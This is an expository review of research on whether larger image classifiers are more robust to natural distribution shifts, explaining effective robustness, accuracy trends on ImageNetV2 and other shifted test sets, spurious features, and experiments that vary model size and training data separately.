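# Does Making a Model Larger Improve Its Robustness to Natural Distribution Shift?

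## What the question means and how robustness is measured

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a machine learning model is trained on and the data it is later applied to. The shift is natural when it comes from how real data was gathered, such as with a different camera, in a later year or at another hospital, and synthetic when someone has deliberately edited the inputs. Models usually lose accuracy under natural shifts. Over time, models have grown from millions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to billions, and larger ones tend to score better on standard tests. It is hard to tell whether size itself makes a model more robust to natural shifts, partly because robustness can mean several things and partly because developers rarely change only a model's size.

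Most of the vocabulary comes from image classification, but it is also used for language models and models that pair images with text.

### One test set, built twice

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers have long used to compare image classifiers. Its standard version has 1,000 classes. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a second test set by closely following the process used for the first. They took photographs from a similar period on Flickr, the original team's source, and showed crowd workers grids of 48 candidates with much the same instructions as before. The new test set, ImageNetV2, has 10,000 images, ten for each class. A classifier would score about the same on both test sets if they were interchangeable, but the classifiers scored roughly 11 to 14 percentage points lower on ImageNetV2.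 One of the best fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. Sampling error on a test of that size is only about one point.

ImageNetV2 contains unaltered pictures, whereas a synthetic corruption edits an existing test image, for example by adding noise, blur or artificial snow. In an adversarial attack, someone adjusts the pixels, often too slightly for a person to notice, until the model gets the image wrong.

Even this shift is not a clean test of robustness. Recht and colleagues tried to match the two test sets on selection frequency, the share of workers who pick an image as a correct example of its class. But they had only about ten workers per image, so each measured frequency was noisy. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) showed how this noise biases the match. If an ImageNet photograph and a new Flickr photograph both have a measured frequency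 of 75%, the Flickr one is more likely to be a doubtful example that scored too high by chance, because ImageNet's builders had already removed most of the doubtful images. After remeasuring the frequencies with 40 workers per image and correcting for the bias, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues estimated that only 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop in accuracy remained unexplained. So a large part of the drop in the field's best-known natural shift may come from the new images being harder to recognise, rather than from a lack of robustness in the models.

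### How the models learn

Ordinary training is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM). A loss function gives each prediction a penalty, and training looks for the parameters that minimise the average penalty over the training set. Every example has the same weight in that average, so a rare kind of example has little influence on it.

Many models are first pretrained on a large, general dataset, then fine-tuned more briefly on labelled examples of a specific task. Some models can perform the task without fine-tuning, which researchers call zero-shot use. The standard example is CLIP, the image-text model that OpenAI introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). CLIP learned to match images with their captions. To classify an image, a user writes a caption for each class ("a photo of a dog") and picks the one whose numerical representation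 is closest to the image's.

Whether a model is used zero-shot or trained further can greatly affect its robustness, even if its size stays the same. When OpenAI's researchers fitted a simple classifier to CLIP's features on the ImageNet training set, ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points, to 85.4%, but average accuracy on seven naturally shifted test sets fell slightly. Comparing a large zero-shot model with a small fine-tuned one therefore doesn't separate the effect of size from the effect of further training.

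### The gap, the trend and effective robustness

In-distribution (ID) accuracy is accuracy on test data from the same distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is accuracy on test data from a shifted distribution. By convention, a zero-shot model's ImageNet accuracy is still called ID accuracy, even though the model was not trained on ImageNet. The robustness gap is ID accuracy minus OOD accuracy, in percentage points.

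The gap is an awkward measure to use, though it is the obvious one. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of two models, one whose accuracy falls from 80% to 75% under a shift and another whose accuracy falls from 90% to 76%. The second is one point more accurate on the shifted data, but it loses 14 points while the first loses 5. Taori and colleagues want to call the first model more robust, but ID accuracy confounds any direct comparison of OOD scores, because a model that is better in general will usually be better on shifted data too.

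Their solution starts from a scatter plot. Each model is a point, with ID accuracy on the horizontal axis and OOD accuracy on the vertical one, and for many shifts the points lie close to a line. That line is the accuracy trend. Write β(x) for the OOD accuracy that the line predicts at ID accuracy x. The effective robustness of a model f is then

ρ(f) = acc_OOD(f) − β(acc_ID(f)).

A model on the line has ρ = 0, and a model above it does better on the shifted data than expected from its ordinary accuracy. If the shifted test is harder for all models, the line is lower and no single model's ρ falls as a result. However, ρ depends on which models were used to fit the line. Taori and colleagues used 78 models trained only on the standard ImageNet training set, without any special robustness technique. These included both large and small models, so both helped determine the expected accuracy on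 the shifted data.

They fitted the line on stretched axes. The logit of an accuracy p is ln(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds of a right answer. It is 0 at 50% and grows without limit as p approaches 100%. One reason for the stretching, which Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, spell out, is that a quantity with a floor and a ceiling can follow a straight line only over a limited range. The line that Recht and colleagues fitted to plain percentages shows the trouble:

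new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

For any model below about 18% on the original test, this predicts a negative accuracy. The other reason is that points near the ceiling are harder to win. Going from 98% to 99% halves the errors, and on the logit scale it covers the same distance as going from 50% to 67%. (Some papers use the probit, the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution, which does nearly the same job.)

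An invented example shows why the choice of measure matters so much for questions about size. Let the trend for some shift be

logit(OOD) = logit(ID) − 1.

A small model has an ID accuracy of 76%, which is a logit of 1.153. Subtracting 1 gives 0.153, which converts back to a predicted OOD accuracy of 53.8%. A larger model has an ID accuracy of 90%, which is a logit of 2.197. Subtracting 1 gives 1.197, or a predicted OOD accuracy of 76.8%. In this example, both models score exactly what the line predicts, and a third model does not.

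| Model | ID accuracy | Trend predicts | OOD accuracy | Gap | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 76% | 53.8% | 53.8% | 22.2 | 0 |
| Large | 90% | 76.8% | 76.8% | 13.2 | 0 |
| Small, above the trend | 76% | 53.8% | 60.0% | 16.0 | +6.2 |

The gap narrows by 9 points from the small model to the large one, but the large model is still exactly as robust as any ordinary model of its accuracy. The third model has a wider gap than the large one, yet it is the only one of the three with any effective robustness. The gap can also widen as models improve. On this same line, raising ID accuracy from 40% to 60% widens the gap from 20.3 to 24.4 points.

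Real models behave this way too. AlexNet, an early and comparatively weak network, lost 12.5 points on ImageNetV2, while the much stronger NASNet-A Large lost 10.3. Recht and colleagues described that pattern as robustness improving with accuracy. The later measure compares each model with the trend, and both networks lie within half a point of it. Because the same data fit both descriptions, a reader who sees the claim that "larger models are more robust" should check which measure it relies on.

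### Three possible answers

Larger models might perform better on unfamiliar data than the trend predicts from their performance on familiar data. In that case, ρ would grow with the number of parameters.

They might instead move along the trend. OOD accuracy would still go up, often with a smaller gap, and for somebody who only wants the most accurate model on new data that may be all that matters. But any other way of gaining the same ID accuracy would have served equally well. Recht and colleagues offer a toy model of how this could come about. Each image has a difficulty τ, which follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ² across a test set. Each model has a skill s and classifies an image correctly with probability Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the normal cumulative distribution. Averaging over the images gives an accuracy of

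Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1)).

On probit axes, accuracy on either test set is then a linear function of skill, so the two accuracies are linearly related. The slope depends only on how much difficulty varies within each set, while the offset also depends on the gap between their average difficulties. If extra parameters only add skill, a larger model moves up the line and stays on it. Recht and colleagues do not claim that this explanation is correct, and it does not allow for a model that is good at one kind of image and bad at another.

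That omission matters for the remaining possibility, that larger models rely more on spurious features. A spurious feature is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but does not define it. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built the Waterbirds dataset around one such cue in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. Its images are photographs of birds pasted onto backgrounds of water or land, and the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training set, waterbirds mostly appear over water and landbirds over land, so the background usually predicts the label. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

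A model that misclassified every waterbird on land would lose just over one point of average accuracy on data with the same mix, so average accuracy is a poor measure of this failure. Worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among all combinations of label and cue (four here), is a better one.

*An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) suggests why increasing a model's size can make it less robust. An overparameterised model has more than enough parameters to fit every training example, so it can reach zero training error by using the background for most images and memorising the few exceptions. A smaller model may not have enough parameters to memorise them. If training gives the exceptions extra weight, the smaller model has to use something that works for them as well, such as the bird. Under plain ERM it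 has much less need to do so, since 56 images hardly change the average loss.

This third answer is compatible with the other two. A model could improve on ImageNetV2, where the score is an average over all sorts of pictures, while getting worse on a rare group. Waterbirds images are composites, so the dataset is not a natural shift. It isolates a cue that real photographs contain, but makes that cue unusually clear-cut.

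### Why size is hard to isolate

Developers release models in several sizes, but those models often differ in other ways too, so plotting robustness against parameter count does not isolate the effect of size. Google trained the largest model in the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), with 27 billion parameters, on 14 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models process), and the smallest, with 1 billion, on 2 trillion. Any difference in robustness between the two could come from the sevenfold difference in training data. The models in Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) differ in the component that processes images. The two smallest have one with 150 million parameters, the 31-billion-parameter model has one with 550 million, and the 12-billion-parameter model has none. OpenAI gave its best CLIP model an extra pass through the data at a higher image resolution.

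One can conclude little from a single high-scoring model. *Perception Encoder* (2025) describes an image-text model whose image component has 1.9 billion parameters. Used zero-shot, it scores 85.2% on ImageNet and 80.2% on ImageNetV2. On the 2019 linear trend, a model with that ImageNet accuracy would score about 74% on ImageNetV2, so this one appears to be well above the trend. But it also learned from 5.4 billion examples, takes images 448 pixels wide, and was trained on captions instead of the class labels used for the older classifiers. Any or all of these factors could be responsible.

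Researchers have several ways to hold the data fixed, or to come close:

- They can train several sizes on one dataset. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) does this with image classifiers, trying different learning rates and regularisation settings at each size so that a badly tuned large model does not pass for a fragile one. The design gives the clearest evidence about cause, but it is expensive, so the models and datasets tend to be small.
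- They can train a whole grid, with several model sizes at each of several data scales, and fit a curve to the results. The curve then gives an estimate of what size does at any one data scale, provided its assumed shape is right.
- They can search released models for matched comparisons. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, started from 194 image-text models and found 11 groups in which the size of the image component varied while model family, training data, resolution and patch size (the size of the squares into which a model cuts an image) stayed the same. Matching costs most of the sample, and it cannot rule out differences that nobody recorded.

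Researchers can also adjust results statistically, though they usually control for accuracy and not for data. *CNS-Bench* (2025) tested classifiers on generated images and found that larger models in the DeiT3 family had smaller accuracy drops. But after controlling for ID accuracy, the correlation between size and OOD accuracy was −0.36, meaning that the larger models did somewhat worse than their ID accuracy predicted. Generated images are not natural shifts, so this result is weak evidence here, but it shows how adjustment can reverse a finding.

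"The same data" also doesn't specify how long each model trains. Data scale means the number of distinct examples, and a developer can pass through those examples as often as the budget allows. CLIP's training, for example, took 32 passes through its 400 million image-caption pairs. It isn't obvious whether a fair comparison should give a small and a large model equal numbers of passes or equal computation. The large model uses far more computation if the passes are equal, but if the computation is equal, it makes fewer passes and its training may end before it has learned what it could.

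A more basic limit is that finding no benefit from model size at one data scale is weak evidence about another. Sarridis and colleagues note that, under the usual scaling laws, model size and data size have to grow together for the best performance. A larger model may therefore need more data before its advantage shows. Training on the 4,795 pictures in Waterbirds could fail to show a benefit that would appear with 400 million image-caption pairs. It could also exaggerate a harm that more varied data would remove.

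## Surveys of released image classifiers

The cheapest way to study the effect of size is to download classifiers that other people have trained, test them all on the same shifted images, and compare the large ones with the small ones. A survey like this can cover hundreds of models, far more than most laboratories could afford to train, but the models rarely differ only in size.

### One line for small and large models

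Most later surveys build on one by Taori and colleagues, who tested 204 ImageNet classifiers in 213 conditions, a few of them natural shifts and most synthetic. They based their accuracy trend on 78 standard models, which vary widely in size and range from AlexNet to EfficientNet, a much more accurate family from 2019.

The line fits the classifiers almost perfectly on ImageNetV2, where its r², the share of the variation in OOD accuracy that the line accounts for, rounds to 1.00. The r² is 0.95 on ObjectNet, whose photographs show objects in varied poses and against varied backgrounds, and 0.95 on a set of video frames. It is 0.83 on a second set of frames, from YouTube, probably because the categories there match ImageNet's poorly. Fits this tight leave little room for size to affect OOD accuracy except by moving a model along the line.

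The main exceptions among the more accurate models were trained on much more data. A ResNet-152 (152 is the number of layers) trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes beat the ImageNetV2 trend by 2.1 points. Several ResNeXt models trained on a billion Instagram images beat it by about 1.5 points, and EfficientNet-L2, trained partly on 300 million images collected by Google, beat it by 1.1. Extra data did not always help, as a ResNet-101 trained on the same 300 million images fell 0.23 points below the trend. The gains are also small in practical terms. EfficientNet-L2 lost 7.5 points on ImageNetV2, compared with the 8.6 points predicted by the trend.

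The survey also includes another ResNet-152, trained only on standard ImageNet, which has an effective robustness of +0.27. The two models have the same number of layers, so the difference of nearly two points probably comes from the data or the training recipe.

Taori and colleagues didn't break their results down by size, but they list every model, so a reader can line up the members of a family:

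| Family and training data | Models, smallest to largest | Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, standard ImageNet | 18, 34, 50, 101, 152 layers | +0.46, +0.12, −0.77, +0.01, +0.27 |
| EfficientNet, standard ImageNet | B0, B1, B2, B3, B4, B5 | −0.79, −0.24, −0.39, −0.48, −0.64, +0.17 |
| ResNeXt-101, a billion Instagram images | 32x8d, 32x16d, 32x32d, 32x48d | +1.59, +1.51, +1.54, +1.26 |
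| BiT-M, images from the 21,841-class ImageNet | R50x1, R101x1, R50x3, R101x3, R152x4 | −0.63, −0.42, −0.76, −1.35, −0.31 |

Effective robustness does not rise steadily with model size in any of the four rows. Most differences within a row are no larger than the sampling error of a 10,000-image test, so the fluctuations are probably noise. The largest Instagram and BiT-M models both score about 85% on ImageNet, but their effective robustness differs by 1.6 points, more than the spread within any row.

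The large models' scores don't rule out an effect of size, because those models helped to fit the line. If size did add robustness, and the large standard models were also the accurate ones, the line would be steeper and every large model would still score close to zero. Ruling this out requires models that differ in size or accuracy, but not both.

The survey includes two comparisons that help separate size from accuracy. SqueezeNet's designers aimed to match AlexNet's accuracy with a fiftieth of the parameters, and it scores 58.2% on ImageNet to AlexNet's 56.5%. Despite the fiftyfold difference in size, their effective robustness is similar, at +0.12 for SqueezeNet and −0.28 for AlexNet. Taori and colleagues also trained ResNet-50 on subsets of ImageNet, ranging from half to a thirty-second of the images. Accuracy fell with the amount of data, but effective robustness did not change. A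 network of fixed size thus moved along the same line as networks of many sizes, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that size changes the line's slope. Both comparisons use only ImageNetV2, and AlexNet and SqueezeNet are weak models by modern standards.

One very large model, EfficientNet-L2, did stand out on one kind of shift. Two video tests count a prediction as correct only if the model also gets the neighbouring, nearly identical frames right. EfficientNet-L2 beat the trend on these tests by 2.4 and 7.4 points, and it was the only model with extra data to combine high accuracy with a substantial gain over the trend. But it was also trained on 300 million extra images with an unusual method, in which a network learns from labels that another network has assigned, so a survey can't separate the effects of size, data and training method.

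### The bend on ImageNet-A

On the ImageNet-A test set, models can seem to become robust suddenly as they get larger. Its creators collected labelled photographs from Flickr and other sites, then kept only the ones that a ResNet-50 got wrong. That ResNet-50 therefore scores zero. Weaker models tend to fail on the same pictures, so they stay close to chance, which is 0.5% for the 200 classes. Models more accurate than ResNet-50 avoid some of its mistakes, and their scores rise sharply. Taori and colleagues report gains of 8% or more on ImageNet-A for each additional percentage point of ImageNet accuracy.

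Suppose a model family's small members are less accurate than ResNet-50 and its large members are more accurate. The small ones get almost nothing right on ImageNet-A and the large ones get a good share, so a plot of accuracy against parameter count looks as if robustness appears suddenly at a certain size. The bend falls at that size because ImageNet-A contains only images that a ResNet-50 misclassified. If a stronger network had been the filter, the bend would have come at a larger size, and some of the same large models would have gotten almost nothing right.

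Taori and colleagues dealt with this by fitting two lines that meet at ResNet-50's accuracy. Techniques meant to improve robustness made little difference when measured against those lines. They also point to a parallel in language. Swag, a test of common-sense inference, used questions that had been filtered against existing models, and the best model at publication scored 59%, compared with 85% for a human expert. Two months later BERT, a new language model, reached 86%.

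### Where the trend holds and where it fails

ImageNet might be a special case, so Miller and colleagues looked for the same pattern elsewhere. They evaluated more than 3,000 trained models, including older methods such as nearest neighbours and random forests. On CIFAR-10, which contains tiny images in ten classes, about a thousand models fell on a line with an R² of at least 0.995 for each of two rebuilt test sets. On FMoW, which contains satellite images, the researchers trained models on pictures from 2002 to 2013 and tested them on pictures from 2016 to 2018. They scored each model by its accuracy in the world region where it did worst, and the R² was still 0.984.

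Miller and colleagues' controlled experiments on CIFAR-10 are the most useful part of their study for the question of size. They varied the settings that govern model size, regularisation and optimisation, then the length of training, then the number of training images (from 1% to 80% of the full set). Each change moved models along the original line, with an R² of 0.99. They found the same pattern on several other datasets, including FMoW. These experiments provide much stronger evidence than a survey of released models can, but CIFAR-10 models are small, and the result may not carry over to models a thousand times larger.

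The effect of pretraining on other data varied by dataset. Networks pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned stayed on the line for FMoW and for the CIFAR-10 rebuild. On iWildCam, which has animal photographs from automatic cameras in different places, they followed a separate line (R² of 0.88), while networks trained from scratch followed a line much less closely (R² of 0.54).

The trend did not hold on Camelyon17, where the task is to spot tumour tissue in microscope images from a hospital that supplied no training data. Models with an ID accuracy of 95% had OOD accuracies anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95%. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the scatter. Without a trend, there is no baseline for measuring whether large models have effective robustness on a shift like this.

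ID and OOD accuracy sometimes even move in opposite directions. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Lin and colleagues (2022) took ten copies of one network, each pretrained from a different random start, and retrained only the last layer on Camelyon17 for one to ten passes through the data. Within nearly every copy, longer training raised ID accuracy slightly and lowered OOD accuracy. The pattern became obvious when they used a method that pushes models to rely on different features. They also found it, to varying extents, on four of five further datasets, including one of scientific papers and the Waterbirds images.

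Earlier surveys missed this inverse pattern because a survey usually includes only one finished version of each released model. When Teney and colleagues kept only the models trained for ten passes over the data and put all the copies in one plot, the pattern vanished and the points formed a vertical band, much as in an earlier large study. Every network in the Camelyon17 experiment was the same size, so the experiment doesn't show whether larger ones overshoot sooner.

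In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned more than 400 networks of different depths and widths on a version of FMoW in which the region of the world predicts the label. They corrupted labels with probability 0.5. Among models that fitted every training label, including the wrong ones, higher ID accuracy went with lower OOD accuracy. The relation was positive when the labels were clean. It was also positive, though weaker, for models that had not fitted all the noise because of early stopping, stronger regularisation or narrower layers.

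This is the clearest hint in these studies of how extra parameters could hurt, since a wider network can memorise bad labels more easily. It is only a hint because Sanyal and colleagues pooled the narrow networks with the ones they had stopped early, and did not report the effect of width alone. Labels scraped from the web are noisy, but rarely as noisy as the labels in this experiment.

### Pretrained models with up to ten billion parameters

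Few of the standard models in the 2020 survey would later have counted as large. Feuer, Joshi and Hegde (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally Robust Models*, added newer models and listed parameter count among the factors they suspected of affecting robustness. They called a classifier robust if it scored at least 75% on ImageNet and kept at least 90% of that accuracy, on average, across five natural shifts. Only three models in their main comparison met both thresholds: CLIP's ViT-L-14, ALIGN and BASIC. All three are image-text models with large image components, trained on at least 400 million examples.

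Feuer and colleagues concluded that capacity is crucial, because CLIP's smaller versions stop improving at a lower level. But the table with those results also clearly shows that size is not enough by itself. The best counterexample is SEER, which has about 10 billion parameters and learned from a billion images without captions. It scores 85.8% on ImageNet but keeps only 68% of that accuracy under shift, while the far smaller ViT-L-14 keeps 94% of its own.

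It is harder to judge from these numbers whether size helps when the rest is in place, because the share of accuracy a model keeps rises along the trend. In the invented example in the previous section, the small model keeps 71% of its accuracy and the large one 85%, although both sit exactly on the line. The same could be true of CLIP's ViT-B-32, which keeps 77%, and the larger ViT-L-14, which is also at least 12 points more accurate on ImageNet. The average also covers five shifts, including ImageNet-A, where the trend bends. Based on the accuracies Feuer and colleagues list, dropping ImageNet-A shrinks the difference between the two models by about a third.

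In *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024) used effective robustness instead. They fitted a trend to 78 models trained from scratch on ImageNet and compared it with 55 pretrained models fine-tuned on ImageNet. The largest had a billion parameters and had been trained on 2 billion image-text pairs. On ImageNetV2, none of the 55 beat the trend by more than 1.80 points. On ImageNet Sketch, which consists of drawings, some beat it substantially.

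Their explanation starts from a simple linear classifier with weights w. Suppose the fine-tuning images vary only within some subspace W of all the possible directions. Gradient descent from starting weights w_init then ends at

ŵ = w* + (the part of w_init at right angles to W),

where w* lies within W and depends only on the fine-tuning data. Within W the data overwrite whatever pretraining had put there. Outside W the data have no say, and the starting weights survive. Pretraining can therefore help with inputs unlike anything in the fine-tuning set, such as drawings after photographs, but not with a misleading correlation among familiar inputs.

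Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested this by editing ImageNet. Pretrained models had a clear advantage when the test images were upside down or had a new colour tint, but almost none when a tint that predicted the label in training no longer did so in testing. The same division seems to hold for natural shifts, although real test sets mix both kinds of input.

If this is right, the flat results on ImageNetV2 are only limited evidence about the effect of size. ImageNetV2 is so similar to ImageNet that pretraining has little to add, and much of the accuracy drop there may come from harder pictures. Size could therefore improve robustness on sketches even if it shows no benefit on ImageNetV2. All 55 models were also fine-tuned, so the 1.80-point ceiling does not apply to zero-shot use.

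### Household objects around the world

Geographic variation is a more practical kind of natural shift. In *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?*, Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues (2023) tested 98 models on two collections of photographs of everyday objects, DollarStreet (54 countries) and GeoDE (six world regions). People photographed and labelled things in their own homes, so nobody picked the images to be difficult for a classifier.

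Average accuracy again rose linearly with ImageNet accuracy, with an R² of 0.93 on DollarStreet, but the slope was shallow. Models that scored 10 points higher on ImageNet scored about 5 points higher on DollarStreet, compared with about 14 points higher on the usual shifted test sets of sketches, renditions and ObjectNet photographs. As models improved, accuracy on photographs from Europe rose almost twice as fast as on those from Africa, and the gap more than tripled from the weakest models to the best.

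That tripling is less serious than it sounds, because a very weak model gets so little right anywhere that its regional difference cannot be large. ResNets already had an average difference of 14.5 points on DollarStreet, compared with 17.0 for the best CLIP model. On GeoDE the figures were 5.0 and 6.5, and ImageNet accuracy did not predict the regional difference. Still, the difference did not shrink, and it may matter more than average accuracy to people whose kitchens the model fails to recognise.

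Richards and colleagues grouped the models by parameter count and by amount of training data. Neither more parameters nor more data reduced the regional difference on either collection. On average, increasing either seemed to widen it slightly, but the error bars were too wide to establish a trend. The model with the smallest regional difference on GeoDE, at 2.5 points, was a DINOv2 with only 86 million parameters, trained on carefully selected images. Retraining only the last layer of another model on DollarStreet photographs cut its difference there from 17.1 to 5.5 points, and on GeoDE, which it had not been trained on, from 4.9 to 1.6. The parameter count hardly changed, so the choice of training images seems to matter much more than size.

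The published version has a narrower title, *Does Progress on Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Performance on Crowdsourced, Global Data?* (2024), which is right because household photographs are only one real-world use among many. In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?*, Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt (2023) tested networks with ImageNet accuracies from 57% to 83% on six practical tasks, such as classifying satellite images. On several of these tasks, networks with higher ImageNet accuracy were also not consistently better.

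### Surveys from 2025 and 2026

More recent surveys include much larger models, but they mostly measure something other than effective robustness under natural shift. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) is the most favourable to size. Across 36 vision models, a tenfold increase in parameters was associated with a 13.4% fall in the rate at which altered images fooled the model, compared with 3.2% for a tenfold increase in data. However, only one of the six kinds of test resembles a natural shift, while the other five edit the images with noise, masks and the like. The models also differ in architecture and training method, so the 13.4% may include the effects of both. Zimmerli and colleagues judged that data quality, architecture and training objective matter more than raw scale.

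Whether larger models are more or less robust depends on the model family. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026) found that larger CLIP models were generally less robust to everyday image edits, while size had a different effect in the DINOv2 family. These edits are synthetic, so the result is weak evidence about natural shift, but it suggests that estimating a single effect of size across pooled families could be misleading.

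The OOD results in *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) point to the training method instead. Image-text models took 14 of the top 15 places for OOD accuracy. The best reached 87%, against 79% for the best model trained on a large collection of images without captions. These scores are not corrected for ID accuracy, so some of the lead could reflect higher ID accuracy. The researchers also repeated several earlier comparisons that disagreed with their own. They reproduced most of the earlier results with similarly small sets of models, but not with their full collection. A conclusion about size based on a few dozen downloaded models could easily change with a larger collection too.

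## Image classifiers trained with size and data varied separately

Released models rarely differ in size alone, so several groups have trained their own image classifiers, varying either the network or the training images while keeping the other fixed. When a larger network does better after training on the same images, extra data can't be the reason. The cost of training limits these experiments to a few networks, most of them small by current standards.

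### Size and data on one grid

In the most thorough of these experiments, Djolonga, Yung and colleagues at Google (*On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks*, 2021) compared a ResNet-50 with a ResNet-101x3, which has about twice as many layers, each three times as wide. Tripling the width multiplies the weights in a typical layer by about nine, so the larger network has well over ten times as many parameters.

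Djolonga and colleagues pretrained the networks on parts of ImageNet-21k, a version of ImageNet with about 13 million images and many more classes than the standard one. They used five dataset sizes, from 1.28 million to all 13 million images, and five training lengths, from about 113,000 to 1.1 million steps. Larger datasets usually need longer training, so testing every combination made it easier to tell which of the two had helped. Each step used 1,024 images, so the longest runs made nearly 900 passes through the smallest dataset but fewer than 90 through the largest. They then fine-tuned every network on standard ImageNet in the same way and tested it on shifted images.

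They report relative changes in error, the share of images a network gets wrong. A 10% relative reduction would take an error of 50% down to 45%. By their summary, replacing the small network with the large one cut error by 5–20%. Training the large network on the most data for the longest time, rather than on the least data for the shortest time, cut its error by 20–30%, except on frames from YouTube videos, where the reduction was smaller.

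Those ranges don't show how much the effects of size and data depend on each other. The table below puts four of the networks on one scale by chaining together the percentages for individual settings. All four trained for 457,000 steps, and the error of the small network trained on 1.28 million images is set at 100.

| Shifted test set | Small network, 1.28M images | Large network, 1.28M images | Small network, 13M images | Large network, 13M images |
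|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 100 | 91 | 83 | 63 |
| ObjectNet | 100 | 96 | 91 | 73 |
| ImageNet video frames | 100 | 92 | 88 | 66 |
| YouTube video frames | 100 | 95 | 91 | 82 |

When both networks were trained on 1.28 million images, the larger one made 9% fewer errors on ImageNetV2 than the smaller one, and with 13 million images it made 25% fewer. The larger network also benefited more from extra data, since training on ten times as much cut its errors by 31%, compared with 17% for the smaller network. Model size would therefore have seemed hardly to matter in an experiment that used only the small dataset, and to matter a lot in one that used only the large dataset.

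The large network lost its advantage when it was trained for too long on too few images. After 1.12 million steps on 1.28 million images, it did no better than the small network on ImageNetV2 and slightly worse on ObjectNet. On 5 million images, extending the large network's training from 457,000 to 1.12 million steps raised its ImageNetV2 error by about 10%. Djolonga and colleagues think the cause is probably overfitting, in which the network learns details of its training images that don't carry over to new ones. With all 13 million images, the longer training did little or no harm.

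The number of images isn't the whole explanation, though. Djolonga and colleagues repeated the experiment with JFT, Google's internal image collection. After the longest training on 1.28 million JFT images, the large network made 16% fewer errors than the small one on ImageNetV2 and 10% fewer on ObjectNet. The extra parameters helped this time, even though the number of images and passes was the same as before. It's unclear from the experiment which property of JFT makes the difference. The grid has no error bars, so gaps of a point or two may be noise.

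### Is the gain out of proportion?

Djolonga and colleagues also make the stronger claim that increasing model and data scale improves OOD performance "disproportionately", while improving ImageNet accuracy only marginally. A model can improve in this way without having any effective robustness.

In the invented example from the first section, the large model lies exactly on the trend, yet its OOD error is half the small model's, a bigger relative reduction than any in the grid. The disproportion can be far greater on ImageNet-A, where the trend bends sharply upwards.

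Comparing the two networks with a trend would require the ImageNet accuracy and OOD accuracy of each. Djolonga and colleagues report only relative changes in OOD error for the networks in the grid, so their data do not allow the comparison.

The closest substitute is a pair of released BiT-M models with the same two architectures, also pretrained on ImageNet-21k and fine-tuned on ImageNet. In the survey by Taori and colleagues, both were slightly below the ImageNetV2 trend, and the difference in their distances from it was within sampling error. At least for this training recipe, the larger network's advantage on ImageNetV2 therefore seems to be about what the trend predicts from its higher ImageNet accuracy.

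ImageNet accuracy predicts performance less closely on other shifts, which leaves more room for a separate effect of model size. In a separate comparison of 39 released models, Djolonga and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.99 between accuracy on ImageNet and on ImageNetV2, but only 0.84 for ObjectNet and 0.85 to 0.88 for the two sets of video frames. They subtracted from each score the part that ImageNet accuracy could predict. The leftover scores on different tests shared one pattern that was too strong to be chance, but Djolonga and colleagues did not test whether model size explains it.

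Image resolution may partly explain why small networks look fragile on these tests. On the video frames, using larger test images or briefly fine-tuning at a higher resolution substantially improved small ResNets and EfficientNets but did not help larger ones. Neither change adds parameters.

### Two sizes with the same ordinary accuracy

If two networks differ in size but have the same ID accuracy, their OOD accuracies can be compared directly, without fitting a trend. Feuer, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget*, happened to produce two such pairs. They built JANuS, a collection that covers 100 of the ImageNet classes and combines about 120,000 carefully labelled photographs with images from other sources. They trained a ResNet-26, a ResNet-50 and a ResNet-50x4 (a ResNet-50 scaled up by a factor of four), each for 256 passes through the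 data.

The shifted tests were ImageNetV2, ImageNet-A, a set of sketches, and a set of "renditions" such as paintings. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Training images | Network | ID accuracy | ImageNetV2 | Sketches | Renditions | ImageNet-A | Average OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 240,000 | ResNet-26 | 85.8 | 77.1 | 46.3 | 46.5 | 20.4 | 47.6 |
| About 240,000 | ResNet-50 | 90.4 | 82.9 | 48.9 | 51.5 | 21.3 | 51.2 |
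| About 240,000 | ResNet-50x4 | 90.3 | 83.8 | 45.8 | 47.8 | 22.9 | 50.1 |
| About 1.2 million | ResNet-50 | 90.8 | 86.3 | 67.8 | 73.1 | 35.0 | 65.6 |
| About 1.2 million | ResNet-50x4 | 90.9 | 86.6 | 66.0 | 71.8 | 38.7 | 65.8 |

The ResNet-50 and the ResNet-50x4 are within 0.1 points of each other in ID accuracy at both data scales. The larger network's average OOD accuracy is 1.1 points lower with 240,000 training images and 0.2 points higher with 1.2 million. The extra parameters therefore bring no visible gain in average robustness when ID accuracy is about equal. The ResNet-26 does worse than the ResNet-50 on every shifted test, but its ID accuracy is also lower, so a trend linking ID and OOD accuracy would predict this.

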